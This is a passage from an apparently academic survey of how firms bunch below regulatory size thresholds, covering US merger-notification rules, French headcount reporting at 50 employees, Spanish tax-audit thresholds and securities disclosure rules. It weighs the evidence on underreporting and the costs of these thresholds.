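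One way to stay below the threshold is an earnout, an extra payment that the seller receives only if the business meets agreed targets after the sale. Suppose a buyer would pay $138 million for a company when the threshold is $133.9 million. The buyer could instead pay $128 million at closing and promise up to $12 million more if sales reach a certain level in two years. The buyer has to estimate what that promise is worth. If its estimate is $5 million, the deal is valued at $133 million and nobody has to file. If the targets are easy to reach, the seller can end up with $140 million.

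Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found that earnouts were more common in deals just below the threshold. But buyers and sellers also use earnouts when they disagree about how well a business will do, so an earnout in a single deal isn't evidence of avoidance.

Another way is to compensate the managers. Buyers were more likely to keep the target's chief executive after a deal just below the threshold. A chief executive who owns a fifth of the company loses $1 million when the price drops by $5 million, and a well-paid job can make up for that. These buyers were also more likely to extend the insurance that protects the target's directors from lawsuits, and to accept larger losses from a seller's broken promises before claiming compensation. These terms are all worth money to the seller but aren't included in the price.

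Consistent with this account, listed companies that bought private ones paid lower premiums over the measured value of the business in deals just below the threshold. When the price is lower and the seller gets the difference in another form, the sale takes place on much the same terms and only the declared size is smaller. That is closer to misreporting than to a real response to the threshold, even when each part of the contract is legal by itself.

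Splitting a purchase to stay below the threshold is harder, because the FTC's rules add the shares a buyer already holds to the ones it is about to buy. If a buyer acquires 40% of a company now and the other 60% next year, the rules count both stakes at the second purchase, even if each is below the threshold on its own.

If negotiation explains the cluster, it should disappear where the price is hard to manage. That is the case for companies listed on the stock market, because their market value is public, their directors are more independent, and their shareholders vote on the sale. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2025) found a clear cluster among private targets and none among listed ones.

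The result for listed companies is based on few deals. Between 2001 and 2019, Aggarwal and Baxamusa counted 104 deals within $10 million below the threshold and 97 within $10 million above it. If deals fall on either side by chance, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 14, so a difference of 7 could easily be chance. But this comparison would probably miss bunching confined to the last $2 million, where about 20 deals would be expected and a 40% excess would be just 8 deals. The test rules out a large shift among listed companies but not a small one close to the threshold. The contrast with private targets is still what one would expect if buyers and sellers were managing the price.

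### Deals that nobody can place

The earlier studies, including the one that found the 40% excess, left out mergers whose price was never published, because researchers can't tell whether such a deal is above or below a threshold. This excludes most mergers. Wollmann's 2023 paper covers more than 123,000 American mergers completed between 1994 and 2011, and 59.7% of them have no public value.

Wollmann found signs that deals with no published price were not just too small to mention. Among these deals, mergers between competitors rose relative to other mergers after 2001, as they did among newly exempt deals, but by 5 to 10 percentage points more. By the end of the period he studied, the number of deals with no published price had also grown by nearly 50% relative to the rest. Lawyers had been warning clients that announcing the terms of an exempt merger could bring it to the attention of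 the authorities.

To estimate the missing prices, Wollmann used a rule that makes listed American companies report the total cash they spend on acquisitions each year. If a company reported $60 million for two acquisitions and published a price of $25 million for one, it must have paid $35 million for the other. This works only for some deals. Most of the prices he recovered were between about $10 million and $100 million in 2022 dollars, and companies would have had to report most of these deals under the original Act.

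Wollmann then estimated how much output was affected by exempt mergers between competitors after the 2001 change. The total was $658 billion, with $385 billion from deals with no published price and $273 billion from the rest. (The article prints the $658 and $273 figures in millions, but the sum only works in billions.) By these estimates, counting only deals with published prices misses more than half of the total. The $385 billion assumes that the prices he could recover are typical of those he couldn't, which is a big assumption because he could recover them only for listed buyers.

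Some large deals go unreported for a different reason. Kepler, McClure and Stewart studied deals between the lower and upper thresholds, where companies must report only if they are large enough. In 2019 these deals were generally priced from $90 million to $359.9 million, and the target needed at least $18 million in assets or, for manufacturers, sales. The test uses the company's ordinary balance sheet, which under American accounting rules omits nearly all the patents, brands and research the company developed itself. So a buyer could pay $300 million for a drug start-up with $5 million of laboratory equipment and not have to file.

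Companies can use this exemption within the rules because it follows from how the law measures size. In 2007 an FTC official agreed with a company that it shouldn't count an intangible asset that would have pushed it over the limit. Kepler, McClure and Stewart estimate that counting these assets would add about 263 reported deals a year. The unreported deals were about as large as the reported ones. Their draft is less clear about how many would be mergers between competitors, giving figures from about 25 a year to more than half of the 263.

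Companies can also change the balance sheet itself. In 2004 the FTC received a letter about a target that planned to pay its shareholders a special dividend, which would have reduced its assets enough to avoid review. Later, a new accounting rule was about to add leases to companies' balance sheets, which would make more deals reportable. Between the rule's announcement and its adoption, the proportion of unreported deals rose by 50%. Some companies seem to have hurried to sell before their measured size went up.

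### Did the extra mergers do any harm?

In response to Wollmann's 2019 paper, Stapp reasonably objected that more mergers are not necessarily bad. Small companies may have merged more after 2001 because merging had become cheaper and less uncertain, and customers may have benefited from the savings. Wollmann wrote that his findings didn't favour one policy over another, because he hadn't measured the harm from the mergers or the benefits of fewer reports.

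Stapp also questioned whether the merging companies competed with each other. Wollmann used four-digit industry codes, which are much broader than the markets antitrust authorities look at. Stapp cited a study of 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s, in which the industry was at least 100 times larger than the affected market in 52 of them. Two funeral homes in the same industry category may be in different states. The agencies also blocked only about 13 mergers a year before 2001 and 9 a year after, too few to tell whether the change let through deals they would otherwise have stopped.

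Kepler, Naiker and Stewart later looked for the harm directly by examining the share prices of other companies in the same industry. A merger that makes two companies more efficient should hurt their rivals, but one that reduces competition should help them, because they can charge more too. Rivals' shares rose more when a deal just below the threshold joined direct competitors. The researchers also found that retail prices rose sharply after such deals, relative to the prices of other products. They found no such evidence after similar deals that went through review.

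This is good evidence that some companies used the threshold to hide mergers that hurt their customers. It's weaker evidence about exempt mergers in general, because companies that keep a merger just under the threshold probably have the most to hide.

Mergers in the dialysis industry can be studied more fully, because patients' health can be measured and competition is local. People with kidney failure need treatment several times a week, so they go to a nearby clinic. Medicare, the government's health insurance programme for older people, sets most of the prices, so clinics compete on quality rather than price. Each clinic is worth only a few million dollars, so a company could buy a rival chain of a dozen or more clinics without reporting the purchase.

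Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, about half of which companies had to report. When a reportable purchase would have made a local market highly concentrated, the FTC forced the buyer to give up the clinic in up to about 90% of cases. For purchases exempt from reporting, the rate was close to zero, even where the buyer gained a monopoly. Wollmann estimates that exemption makes enforcement about 90% less likely.

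After exempt purchases that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share who went to hospital rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann adjusted these figures for how ill the patients already were. Both rates had been stable before the purchases, so the buyers are unlikely to have simply picked clinics that were already getting worse.

He also built a model to estimate what would have happened if companies had reported every dialysis merger. The estimated benefit was about $2.1 billion, mostly the value of longer lives, and the extra cost to the government was about $10 million. He didn't count the cost to the companies, but even if each of the roughly 2,000 exempt changes of ownership had cost $100,000 to report, the total would have been $200 million, about a tenth of the benefit. The estimate assumes that the FTC would have treated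 the exempt purchases as strictly as it treated the reported ones. Monopolies are also unusually dangerous in dialysis, so the same calculation for pest control or car dealers would presumably produce a much smaller benefit.

Several studies find that unreported mergers also reduce innovation. Aggarwal and Baxamusa cite Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), who found that established drug companies bought newcomers to shut down their projects. Kepler, McClure and Stewart found that unreported drug deals were over three times more likely than reported ones to combine overlapping projects, and that the buyers were then over three times as likely to end those projects. Unreported targets tend to be younger companies with earlier-stage research, which often fails anyway. The researchers found no difference in the buyers' ability to develop drugs, but that doesn't fully rule out other explanations.

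The listed companies that Aggarwal and Baxamusa studied help with this problem because they showed no sign of managing their prices, so the deals just under the threshold should resemble those just above it. In their wider sample of deals within $50 million of the threshold, patents relative to company assets fell by about 15% after unreported mergers and rose by about 15% after reported ones. The companies in the two groups were different to begin with, so they also compared only the 201 deals within $10 million of the threshold, and again found less investment and innovation after the unreported mergers. ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023) similarly describes unreported mergers between competitors reducing innovation compared with reported ones.

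Filing once also seems to affect how a company behaves later. Aggarwal and Baxamusa found that unreported mergers did more damage to investment and innovation when the buyer hadn't yet made a reportable one. They suggest that a company expects the agencies to keep watching once they have looked at it. The difference might also arise because a company that has just made a large purchase has less need to remove small rivals.

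These results answer much of Stapp's objection, but they don't prove that the threshold is too low or too high. Regulators ask no further questions about roughly 92% of reported deals, and every company that files has to pay to do so. The harm also varies a lot between industries. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* (2026) compares industries that were more and less exposed to the 2001 change over the following two decades. The more exposed industries shifted more towards larger deals, deals within the same industry and deals by repeat buyers, and the pattern differed sharply between goods and services industries. PYMNTS's article of the same title (2026) reports that serial and same-industry acquisitions grew particularly strongly in services.

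This fits the dialysis study, since a company that buys clinics one at a time can dominate a city without ever making a large purchase. But the study reports associations, and industries that were more exposed to the change may have been heading towards consolidation anyway. The shift towards larger deals may also be partly due to incomplete records, because Wollmann found that companies increasingly did not disclose the price of their smaller ones.

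## French firms below 50 employees

Researchers can check the size that French firms declare, because two government records count the same workers. In the merger studies, they had to infer from earnouts and managers' contracts that some companies kept a price down on paper. The second French record casts doubt on much of economists' long-held view that French firms are a clear case of a law keeping businesses small.

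### What begins at 50

French law adds duties to employers as they grow. Labour lawyers and business people generally agree that costs rise most at 50 employees, according to Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*. In the years they studied, a firm that reached this size had to:

- set up a works council, a committee of elected employees that management must inform before decisions such as mass redundancies
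- give the council a budget and its members paid time for their work
- set up a health and safety committee
- share profits with its staff, if profits were high enough
- accept a union representative if the workers wanted one
- follow a more demanding procedure to dismiss ten or more people at once
- send the labour ministry a monthly report on its employment contracts

Only the last of these is a reporting duty, and payroll software usually produces the report automatically. Most of the burden comes from sharing money and authority with staff. The 50-employee threshold, like the VAT threshold, is therefore weak evidence of how firms would react to a reporting requirement alone.

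### A break in the line

Garicano and colleagues used tax filings from 1995 to 2007, which cover about 2.2 million firms a year. Their main estimates come from the 41,067 manufacturers that had between 10 and 1,000 employees in 2000.

In most countries, the number of firms of a given size follows a power law, falling by a constant percentage for each 1% increase in size. A power law is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic scales. Among French manufacturers, there are between a quarter and a third as many firms at twice a given size.

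The line breaks around 50 employees. A bulge of firms starts at about 46 employees and peaks at 49, and there are too few firms between 50 and about 58. From about 59 employees, the line continues at the same slope but lower.

Garicano and colleagues explain this with a model in which better managers run larger firms. A manager of ability α who employs n workers produces αf(n), where f grows more slowly as n rises because a manager can supervise only so many people. The firm pays each worker a wage w. Above 49 workers, it also pays a fixed cost F, and the cost of each worker rises from w to τw. If τ is 1.02, the duties work like a 2% tax on labour.

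Weaker managers never want 50 workers, so the duties don't affect their choice directly. The best managers accept the duties because staying small would cost them too much. Those in between stop at 49. The marginal firm, which is equally well off either way, satisfies

αf(49) − 49w = αf(m) − τwm − F

The left side is the firm's profit with 49 workers. The right side is its profit if it accepts the duties and picks the best size, m, under them. The paper estimates m at about 59, which explains the valley, because a firm that accepts the duties goes straight to 59 or more workers.

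By the paper's estimates, the marginal firm earns about 16 times one worker's yearly wage at either size. Without the duties, and with the same wages, it would employ about 66 people and earn only about 3% more. So a firm can give up a quarter of its planned size and lose very little profit, much as in the simple model of stopping short.

The model predicts no firms in the valley, but some appear in the data. Garicano and colleagues attribute these firms mainly to errors in measuring employment. The various laws also count employees in slightly different ways, and a growing firm may pass through the valley because hiring many people at once is expensive.

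### Why the lower line points to a cost per worker

As in Kaplow's model, a fixed cost gives a firm that has decided to comply no reason to shrink. If the duties cost the same at any size, there would be a bulge just below 50 employees and a valley just above, but beyond the valley the line would return to roughly its old height.

If the duties instead add 2.3% to the cost of each worker, every large firm shrinks by about 11%, so one that would have had 200 employees has about 179. On the chart, this lowers the whole line beyond the valley by about 9%. A lower line is therefore evidence of a cost that grows with the workforce.

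The calculation runs backwards from the height of the line:

τ = T^(−(1−θ)/(β−1))

T is the height of the line beyond the valley as a share of its height without the break, about 0.912. β is the slope of the power law, 1.8. θ describes how output grows with the workforce. It is 0.8, so a firm with 10% more workers produces about 8% more. These values give an exponent of −0.25 and a τ of 1.023, which is the 2.3% tax on labour.

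The standard error is 0.8 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a tax of about 0.7% to 3.9%. The estimate also depends on θ. Garicano and colleagues could not estimate θ well from the size distribution, so they took their main value from earlier research. The estimated tax is 5.9% if θ is 0.5 and 0.7% if θ is 0.9, although the model fits the data worse at 0.9.

The bulge at 49 employees is smaller than a cost of 2.3% per worker should produce. The model can match it only with a negative fixed cost, as if each firm that crossed the threshold received a bonus worth 94% of one worker's yearly pay. Garicano and colleagues suggest that firms learn something useful from the records they have to keep. That is possible, but the negative cost could also mean that the model doesn't describe the bulge correctly.

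With this bonus, the duties cost a firm with exactly 50 employees only about a fifth of one worker's pay, or roughly €6,700 a year. Nearly all of the estimated burden on the economy therefore comes from the lower line, which affects every large firm, rather than from the bulge just below 50 employees.

Gourio and Roys, in the 2014 version of their study, instead model the duties as a sunk cost, which a firm pays once, when it first crosses the threshold. Garicano and colleagues object that firms stayed at 49 even if they had employed 50 or more people in the previous five years and so had presumably already paid. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, who studied innovation, argue that firms near the threshold avoid new products or methods that might make them grow past it.

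### From 2.3% to 3.4% of GDP

Garicano and colleagues estimate the total loss at about 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages are fully flexible. The loss depends on wages because large firms hire fewer people when each worker costs more. If wages can then fall far enough everywhere, exempt small firms hire the people that large firms don't, and nearly everyone still has a job; otherwise, some people stay unemployed.

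| | Fully flexible wages | Partly rigid wages |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' spending on the duties, share of GDP | 1.30% | 1.30% |
| Lost output, share of GDP | 0.02% | 2.15% |
| Total loss, share of GDP | 1.33% | 3.45% |
| Extra unemployment, percentage points | 0 | 2.6 |

If wages are flexible, almost all of the loss is money that firms spend on the duties, and it is a loss only if nobody benefits from that spending. Garicano and colleagues reason that workers who valued works councils and the other things the duties provide would accept lower pay at firms that have them, but they found no fall in pay at the threshold. They acknowledge that the duties could still help people outside the firm, for example if safer workplaces reduce public health spending.

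The larger figure depends on a stronger assumption. France has a high minimum wage and powerful unions, so the paper assumes that wages fall only 70% as far as they would in a flexible market. The 70% is set so that the model produces 2.6 points of extra unemployment, the whole gap between French and American structural unemployment (the part that remains when the economy is neither booming nor in recession). That is a lot to attribute to the duties that begin at 50 employees, since French and American labour markets differ in many other ways.

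Two other methods gave similar results. One used research on how the minimum wage affects other wages, and gave a wage flexibility of 67% and a total loss of 3.7% of GDP. The other used the finance ministry's economic model, and gave 62% and 4.0%. These checks make the 70% estimate of French wage flexibility more believable. But the implied unemployment is still around 3% of the workforce, and that figure depends on the 2.3% tax estimate being right.

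### Two counts of the same workers

The firm sizes in this research come mainly from a box on the tax return, where the employer writes the average of its headcounts at the end of each quarter. French employers must also send the social security system a record of every job, with its start date, end date, hours and pay.

*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) used those job records to calculate the size each firm should have declared on its tax return between 2002 and 2015, with the same definition and accounting year as the return. The sizes that employers declared have a large peak at 48 and 49 employees, while the recalculated sizes have no visible peak and no sudden drop at 50.

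This may be because employers declared too few workers, or because errors in the rebuilt sizes blur a real peak. Askenazy and colleagues tested which explanation was right by comparing each firm's declared and rebuilt sizes.

Only 10 to 20% of firms declared exactly the rebuilt number of employees. About half declared fewer, even at 30 or 40 employees, where they had little to gain, so it seems that many employers report their size carelessly. But the share that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to about 70% as the rebuilt size reached 50, and careless employers would have no reason to make more mistakes there.

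Firms at or above the threshold are unusually likely to understate their workforce by exactly enough to declare 49 workers. The share of firms declaring exactly one worker too few jumps at a reconstructed size of 50, and the share declaring exactly two too few jumps at 51. The pattern continues upwards, so a firm with 60 workers is unusually likely to leave out eleven. The jumps get smaller as the understatement grows, but they are still visible for firms more than 20 workers above the threshold.

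If the rebuilt sizes were simply inaccurate, some firms that really had 49 workers would appear to have 50, and others would appear to have 48. The firms in the second group would seem to have declared one worker too many, which would produce a spike of overstatement at 48. There is no such spike. This is strong evidence that many employers deliberately wrote 49. (An inspector could make the same comparison for AI training runs if a second record of their size existed.)

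Garicano and colleagues had thought misreporting unlikely. They pointed to fines, prison sentences and France's 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. They also argued that workers are much harder to hide than income. These employers misreported without hiding anyone, by registering their workers with the social security system and then writing a smaller number on a different form.

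Some evidence also seemed to show that firms were really avoiding new hires. Just below 50 employees, investment per worker and productivity were unusually high, and yearly hours per worker rose from about 1,650 to 1,710, as if firms were using machines and overtime in place of new staff. But understated headcounts could produce all of these patterns. If a firm with 53 workers declares 49, its investment per worker looks about 8% higher than it is.

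### Why the false number carried little risk

Understating the number of employees on a tax return seems to gain an employer nothing, because the duty to have a works council depends on a different count, of full-time equivalents, in which a half-time worker counts as half. During most of the period, a firm that had reached 50 full-time equivalents in at least 12 of the previous 36 months had to set up a council within a year.

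In practice, the headcount on a firm's tax return mattered more than the full-time equivalents that the law counts. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms that had a works council, or had at least tried to elect one, in the following year jumped from about 25% to about 60% when the declared headcount reached 50. When they sorted the same firms by reconstructed full-time equivalents, there was practically no jump at 50. Profit-sharing payments followed the same pattern. More than half of the firms with around 70 full-time equivalents had not reported a works council election to the authorities.

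The likely reason is that hardly anybody could check the legal count. Firms file their accounts with the commercial courts, and websites publish the size range that each firm declares there. A union looking for firms that ought to have a council could see only that range. Staff representatives could see a list of employees, but it omitted part-time workers' hours. Only an accountant appointed by the works council had a right to all the figures, so workers without a council couldn't get the figures they needed to prove that they were entitled to one. Unions gained access to some of the social security data only in 2016, and only for firms where they were already present.

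The employer also risked very little from the tax authority. The headcount on the return generally doesn't affect the tax a firm owes, so misreporting it brings no fine. INSEE, the French national statistics office, describes the number as unchecked and of average quality. Labour inspectors could demand a firm's full records, but Askenazy and colleagues read thousands of pages of the inspectors' reports and found no sign of them verifying firms' sizes. The inspectors raised only a few dozen disputes a year about employee representation.

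Lying to the social security system was far riskier. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), a shorter summary of the research, describes heavy fines for each missing or false entry. An employer who wanted to postpone the duties therefore had reason to change the other headcount instead, which carried almost no risk.

Even when workers challenged a firm, the case could take years. One employer paid no profit share for 2005, saying it had fewer than 50 workers. The works council it later set up appointed an auditor, who counted 50.31 workers for November 2004 and 50.00 for January 2005. The employer's auditor counted 49.98 and 49.67 for the same months. France's highest civil court accepted the council's figures in June 2017.

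### Did the threshold slow firms down?

If firms only claimed to have stayed at 49 employees, the duties that start at 50 may not have slowed their growth much. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms declaring 49 employees added as many actual workers the following year as firms declaring 50 or more.

Among firms whose rebuilt size was between 50 and 54, those that declared fewer than 50 employees later grew at similar rates to those that declared 50 or more. Ten years later, the firms that had understated their size were almost as likely as the others to be above 50, both on paper and in reality. For most of them, understating their size seems to have postponed the duties by some years.

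This comparison can't prove that the threshold had no effect on growth. The firms that understated their size had been growing much faster than the others beforehand, and their growth might have continued without the threshold. Askenazy and colleagues found that real growth varied slightly less among firms just below the threshold than among those just above it, which suggests that some firms held back their growth.

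The duties cost employers money. Yearly profit per employee drops from about €6,400 for firms that declare 40 to 49 workers to about €5,300 for those above the threshold, a difference of about €55,000 for a firm of 50. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit-sharing. They argue that much of the drop is a transfer from owners to staff rather than a loss to the country.

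But their calculation seems to contain an error. It puts the works council's budget, 0.2% of the wage bill, at about €29,000. A firm with 50 workers who earn about €29,000 each has a wage bill of €1.45 million, and 0.2% of that is €2,900. With that figure, works councils and profit-sharing explain about €30,000 of the €55,000, or a little over half. The rest could come from other duties, lost subsidies for small firms, or owners moving profits to earlier years before they have to share them.

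Askenazy and colleagues don't claim that the duties are costless, since employers who report a false headcount presumably want to avoid something. But they doubt that the misreporting reveals the cost to the firm. A manager may dislike sharing control with elected staff even if the works council does the business no harm. The size distribution would then reflect managers' preferences as much as costs.

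### The sizes of French firms since 2015

France Stratégie, a research body attached to the prime minister's office, repeated the comparison with newer data in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025). The tax filings for 2018 showed 1,213 firms declaring 49 employees and only 537 declaring 50. The social security data for the same year had no marked peak, whether workers were counted on 31 December, averaged over the year or converted to full-time equivalents. A third of the tax filings gave no headcount.

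A smaller effect appeared further from the threshold. Mikayelyan and colleagues fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the numbers of firms with 12 to 150 full-time equivalents, leaving out those between 30 and 70. From 2015 to 2022, there were on average about 4,400 more firms a year between 30 and 49 than the line predicted. If all the extra firms had crossed 50, France would have had about 15% more firms above the threshold in 2018.

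Firms in this range also grew a little less often. Of those with 46 to 49 workers in 2015, 39% had reached 50 by 2018, while 48% of those with 56 to 59 had reached 60. This could mean some owners start limiting growth long before the threshold, perhaps because they don't want to build a business that will soon have to cross it.

But the surplus is much less reliable than the peak in the tax filings, because it depends on the assumption that the line would be straight without the threshold. For example, the estimate for subsidiaries alone, about 4,700 firms, is larger than the estimate for all firms together, because each group has its own line. Also, if the number of firms drops at 50 employees, as Garicano and colleagues say, a single line fitted across the threshold would run too low just below it and create an apparent surplus there. A 9% drop would probably explain only part of the surplus,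 which was 13% of independent firms in that range and 24% of subsidiaries.

Mikayelyan and colleagues also checked whether firms were growing while avoiding the threshold. They found no extra tendency among firms near 50 employees to create or join a group of companies, use more capital per worker, or rely on apprentices and trainees, who don't count towards the threshold. The capital result fits the idea that the high investment per worker in the older tax data came partly from understated headcounts. The researchers had no suitable data on subcontracting, which industrial firms used to avoid thresholds between 1984 and 2003, according to earlier research.

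### The 2020 reform

Since January 2020, a firm counts as having crossed a threshold only after five consecutive years at or above it, and one full calendar year below restarts the count. If the prospect of new duties was keeping firms small, this delay should have encouraged some of them to grow. Mikayelyan and colleagues found no such change. The surplus of firms with 30 to 49 employees was about 4,800 in both 2015 and 2022.

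This weakens the case that the duties caused the surplus, but it's not a strong test. The reform was only three years old in 2022, and the pandemic took up much of that time. Owners who plan far ahead may also care little about a five-year delay. The delay covers only some of the duties, including profit-sharing. The rules for the committee that has since replaced the works council still use the labour code's employee count.

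Meanwhile, the peak just below 50 employees in the tax filings was shrinking. In 2016, 39 firms declared 50 or 51 workers for every 100 that declared 48 or 49, and by 2022 the figure was 52. The reform may have made employers less afraid to report the true number. But the change began before 2020, and since 2018 the social security agencies have sent each firm an official count of its workers, which some employers may have copied onto their tax returns. The surplus in the social security data barely changed over the same period, which suggests that it has a different cause from the peak in the tax filings.

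### What each side can still maintain

Askenazy and colleagues argue that the peak at 49 employees comes mostly from false declarations, and the French government's newer figures support them. The firms in that peak therefore can't be assumed to have stopped hiring. False declarations also undermine studies that rely only on the sizes employers declared, and they say these include Gourio and Roys's study and the 2021 working paper by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen. Askenazy and colleagues' findings on works councils also cast doubt on any cost estimate that assumes every firm above 50 employees complies.

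Garicano and colleagues can reply that their estimate never depended much on the peak. They also ran their model on social security data, including full-time equivalents, and found a weaker peak but about the same cost per worker, because that estimate comes from the lower line among larger firms. A line that is 9% lower is hard to see on a chart of firms with 30 to 70 workers, so Askenazy and colleagues' smooth charts don't rule it out.

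The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether the duties explain any of the drop to the lower line. The model assumes that without them, the number of firms would follow one straight line from 10 to 1,000 employees. If the true line curves gently downwards, fitting two parallel lines turns the curve into a step, and the estimated tax doesn't exist. The method doesn't produce a large step at every threshold, since the estimated cost per worker is almost zero at 10 employees, where some lighter duties begin. A more convincing check would be a placebo test on the social security data, with false thresholds such as 80 or 150 employees.

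## Thresholds that trigger only monitoring or disclosure

French firms that reach 50 employees have to share profits and authority with their staff, and companies that notify a merger may have it blocked. Neither case shows whether firms would change their behavior just to avoid scrutiny. A better test is a threshold where only the scrutiny changes and taxes and other obligations stay the same, which Spain has had since 1995.

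### More auditors above €6 million

The Spanish tax authority has a special unit for firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms on either side of this threshold pay the same tax rates and report the same information, including their transactions with suppliers and clients. But the unit has more auditors per firm than the rest of the tax authority, and they are better qualified, so they are more likely to notice a discrepancy in a firm's accounts.

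Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, examined 285,570 sets of accounts from 1995 to 2007 and found firms clustered just below €6 million in revenue in every year. On average, firms that would have been slightly above the threshold reported about €94,000 less revenue because of it.

That average includes many firms that did not change their reported revenue. The estimates imply that about two-thirds of the firms expected in the first €100,000 above the threshold stayed there. The firms that responded cut their reported revenue by €276,000 to €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%.

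To find out whether these firms sold less or only declared less, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at spending on materials and wages as a share of revenue. A firm that really cuts back is more productive than the smaller firms it joins, so it spends less for each euro of sales. A firm that hides sales still has to buy the materials for them, so its spending looks high next to its revenue. It may also exaggerate its purchases to save corporate tax and VAT, and understate its wages to save payroll tax. Each response should produce a different jump in the averages at the threshold:

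| How firms stay below | Materials, share of revenue | Wages, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Selling less | Jumps up | Jumps up |
| Hiding sales | Drops | Drops |
| Hiding sales, exaggerating materials and understating wages | Drops | Jumps up |
| **What the accounts showed** | **Dropped from almost 80% to 78%** | **Rose from 10% to 11%** |

So lower sales can't be the whole explanation, although we can't tell from the test how many firms hid sales and how many sold less. Firms in sectors with larger workforces didn't bunch less. We would expect them to bunch less if firms with many workers rarely hid sales because more people could report the firm.

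Firms that were underreporting profits had a financial reason to stay below the threshold. Firms below it reported taxable profits of about 5% of revenue and firms above it about 6%, and the gap was about the same far from the threshold. For a firm with €6 million of revenue, that difference is €60,000 of profit, or roughly €20,000 a year in corporate tax.

Spain also had a lower tax rate for small firms, but firms didn't cluster below its revenue threshold. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez call this remarkable, but the tax saving was small. According to the online appendix to *Under the Radar* (2017), the lower rate, 30% instead of 35%, covered only the first €90,000 or so of profit, and later €120,000. It saved a firm at most €4,500 to €6,000 a year, which may have been too little to make firms stay below the threshold.

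Bunching was also strongest where the extra auditors could find evidence of evasion. In sectors such as metal manufacturing and transport, which sell mostly to other businesses, the average response was between €110,000 and €150,000. Among retailers, restaurants and hotels it was between €60,000 and €70,000. Restaurants may well evade more tax than metal manufacturers, but their cash sales leave even a good auditor little to check.

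A French reform reduced the detail that people below a certain level of wealth had to give in their wealth tax returns. Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and colleagues (2023), in *Tax Design, Information, and Elasticities*, found that the wealth these people reported then grew about 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly. In a 2025 version, Garbinti and colleagues report no change in the income that third parties reported for these taxpayers, which suggests that the taxpayers were hiding wealth rather than losing it.

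According to Garbinti and colleagues, the response to the disclosure rule was ten times larger than the response to tax rate changes. Some of this difference may come from the shape of the thresholds, because the tax rates changed at kinks, which also produced little bunching in Pakistan.

### Keeping accounts from competitors

Publishing accounts only lets other people read them, unlike a tax audit, which can lead to a demand for money. In countries such as Germany and the UK, a small private company has to publish little more than a short balance sheet. A larger one also has to publish an income statement, which competitors can use to judge how well it is doing. A company usually moves up a category when it exceeds two of the three limits on assets, sales and employees for two years in a row.

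This is close to a pure disclosure rule, because the companies have to prepare full accounts for their owners and the tax authority anyway. They are not listed on a stock market, so they don't have to worry about how investors will react. By publishing, they mainly lose secrecy from their competitors.

*Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya, 2018) studied companies within 2% of these thresholds in 12 countries between 2003 and 2011. Governments moved the thresholds at different times, so the researchers could compare companies of the same size in years with and without the rule. At least 8% of the companies that would have been just above a threshold for publishing an income statement managed to stay below it, compared with at least 4% for thresholds that required an outside audit. Audit fees are about 6% of a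 small company's earnings, so many owners seem to dislike publishing their profits at least as much as paying for an audit.

An 8% effect is much smaller than the 40% excess below the merger threshold. By the rule of thumb given earlier, researchers can distinguish an 8% excess from chance only if they expect more than 600 cases just below the threshold.

Companies that shrank to avoid publishing an income statement reduced their assets by about 6.5% on average. A company can do this by selling unpaid customer invoices at a discount and using the money to repay debt, which Bernard and colleagues calculate would cost about 8% of a year's earnings. But the rules apply only to assets at the end of the year, so a company could sell invoices in December and let them build up again from January. The 6.5% may therefore overstate how much business these companies gave up.

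Bernard and colleagues think few companies falsified their accounts, because tax authorities check them and managers can go to prison for false reporting. But some French employers understated their headcounts even though they faced penalties on paper, which weakens this argument.

### Staying small on the stock market

The US applies some rules to listed companies according to their public float, which is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied three thresholds:

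- **$25 million, until 2008:** companies below it could publish shorter reports with less financial detail
- **$75 million, from 2002:** companies below it didn't have to pay an outside auditor to vouch for their internal controls
- **$700 million, from 2012:** recently listed companies below it had less to disclose and didn't need that auditor either

They found clusters below all three thresholds while the rules applied, but not in the years before or after. Placebo tests also found nothing.

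Companies lowered their float by paying out more cash to shareholders and borrowing to replace it, while investment and total assets stayed about the same. They were also more likely to release bad news in the quarter when the authorities measure the float, but not in the next one. This looks more like the merger deals with earnouts than like scaling down a project.

Ewens and colleagues then estimated what the rules cost. If a company's ideal float is z and it cuts its float to e, the cost of carrying too much debt is

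½βηqr²z(1 − e/z)²

β measures how quickly debt becomes more expensive as a company borrows more, η is the float as a share of the company's book assets, q is the ratio of its market value to its book value, and r is the interest rate. The cost grows with the square of the cut, as it roughly does in the model of a project that stops short. For the marginal company, the cost of the extra debt exactly equals the cost of the rules. Ewens and colleagues worked out how large that company was from the difference between the distributions with and without the threshold.

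In the published version, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) put the cost at 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the thresholds. For a company worth $75 million, that is $0.9 million to $1.35 million. They estimate that the three sets of rules together cost the median listed company 4.3% of its value, with a range of 2.1% to 6.3% depending on how they extrapolate to companies of other sizes.

*Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* reports only modest bunching below $75 million from 2003 to 2009 and virtually none from 2010 to 2015. It also points out that bunching can't measure the cost of the rules unless one knows what it costs to manage the float, which nobody observes. Ewens and colleagues use an outside estimate of the cost of debt instead. But if a company can lower its float for just a few weeks around the measurement date, avoiding the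 rules is cheaper than their formula assumes, and the rules may cost less than they estimate.

### Deals that never happen

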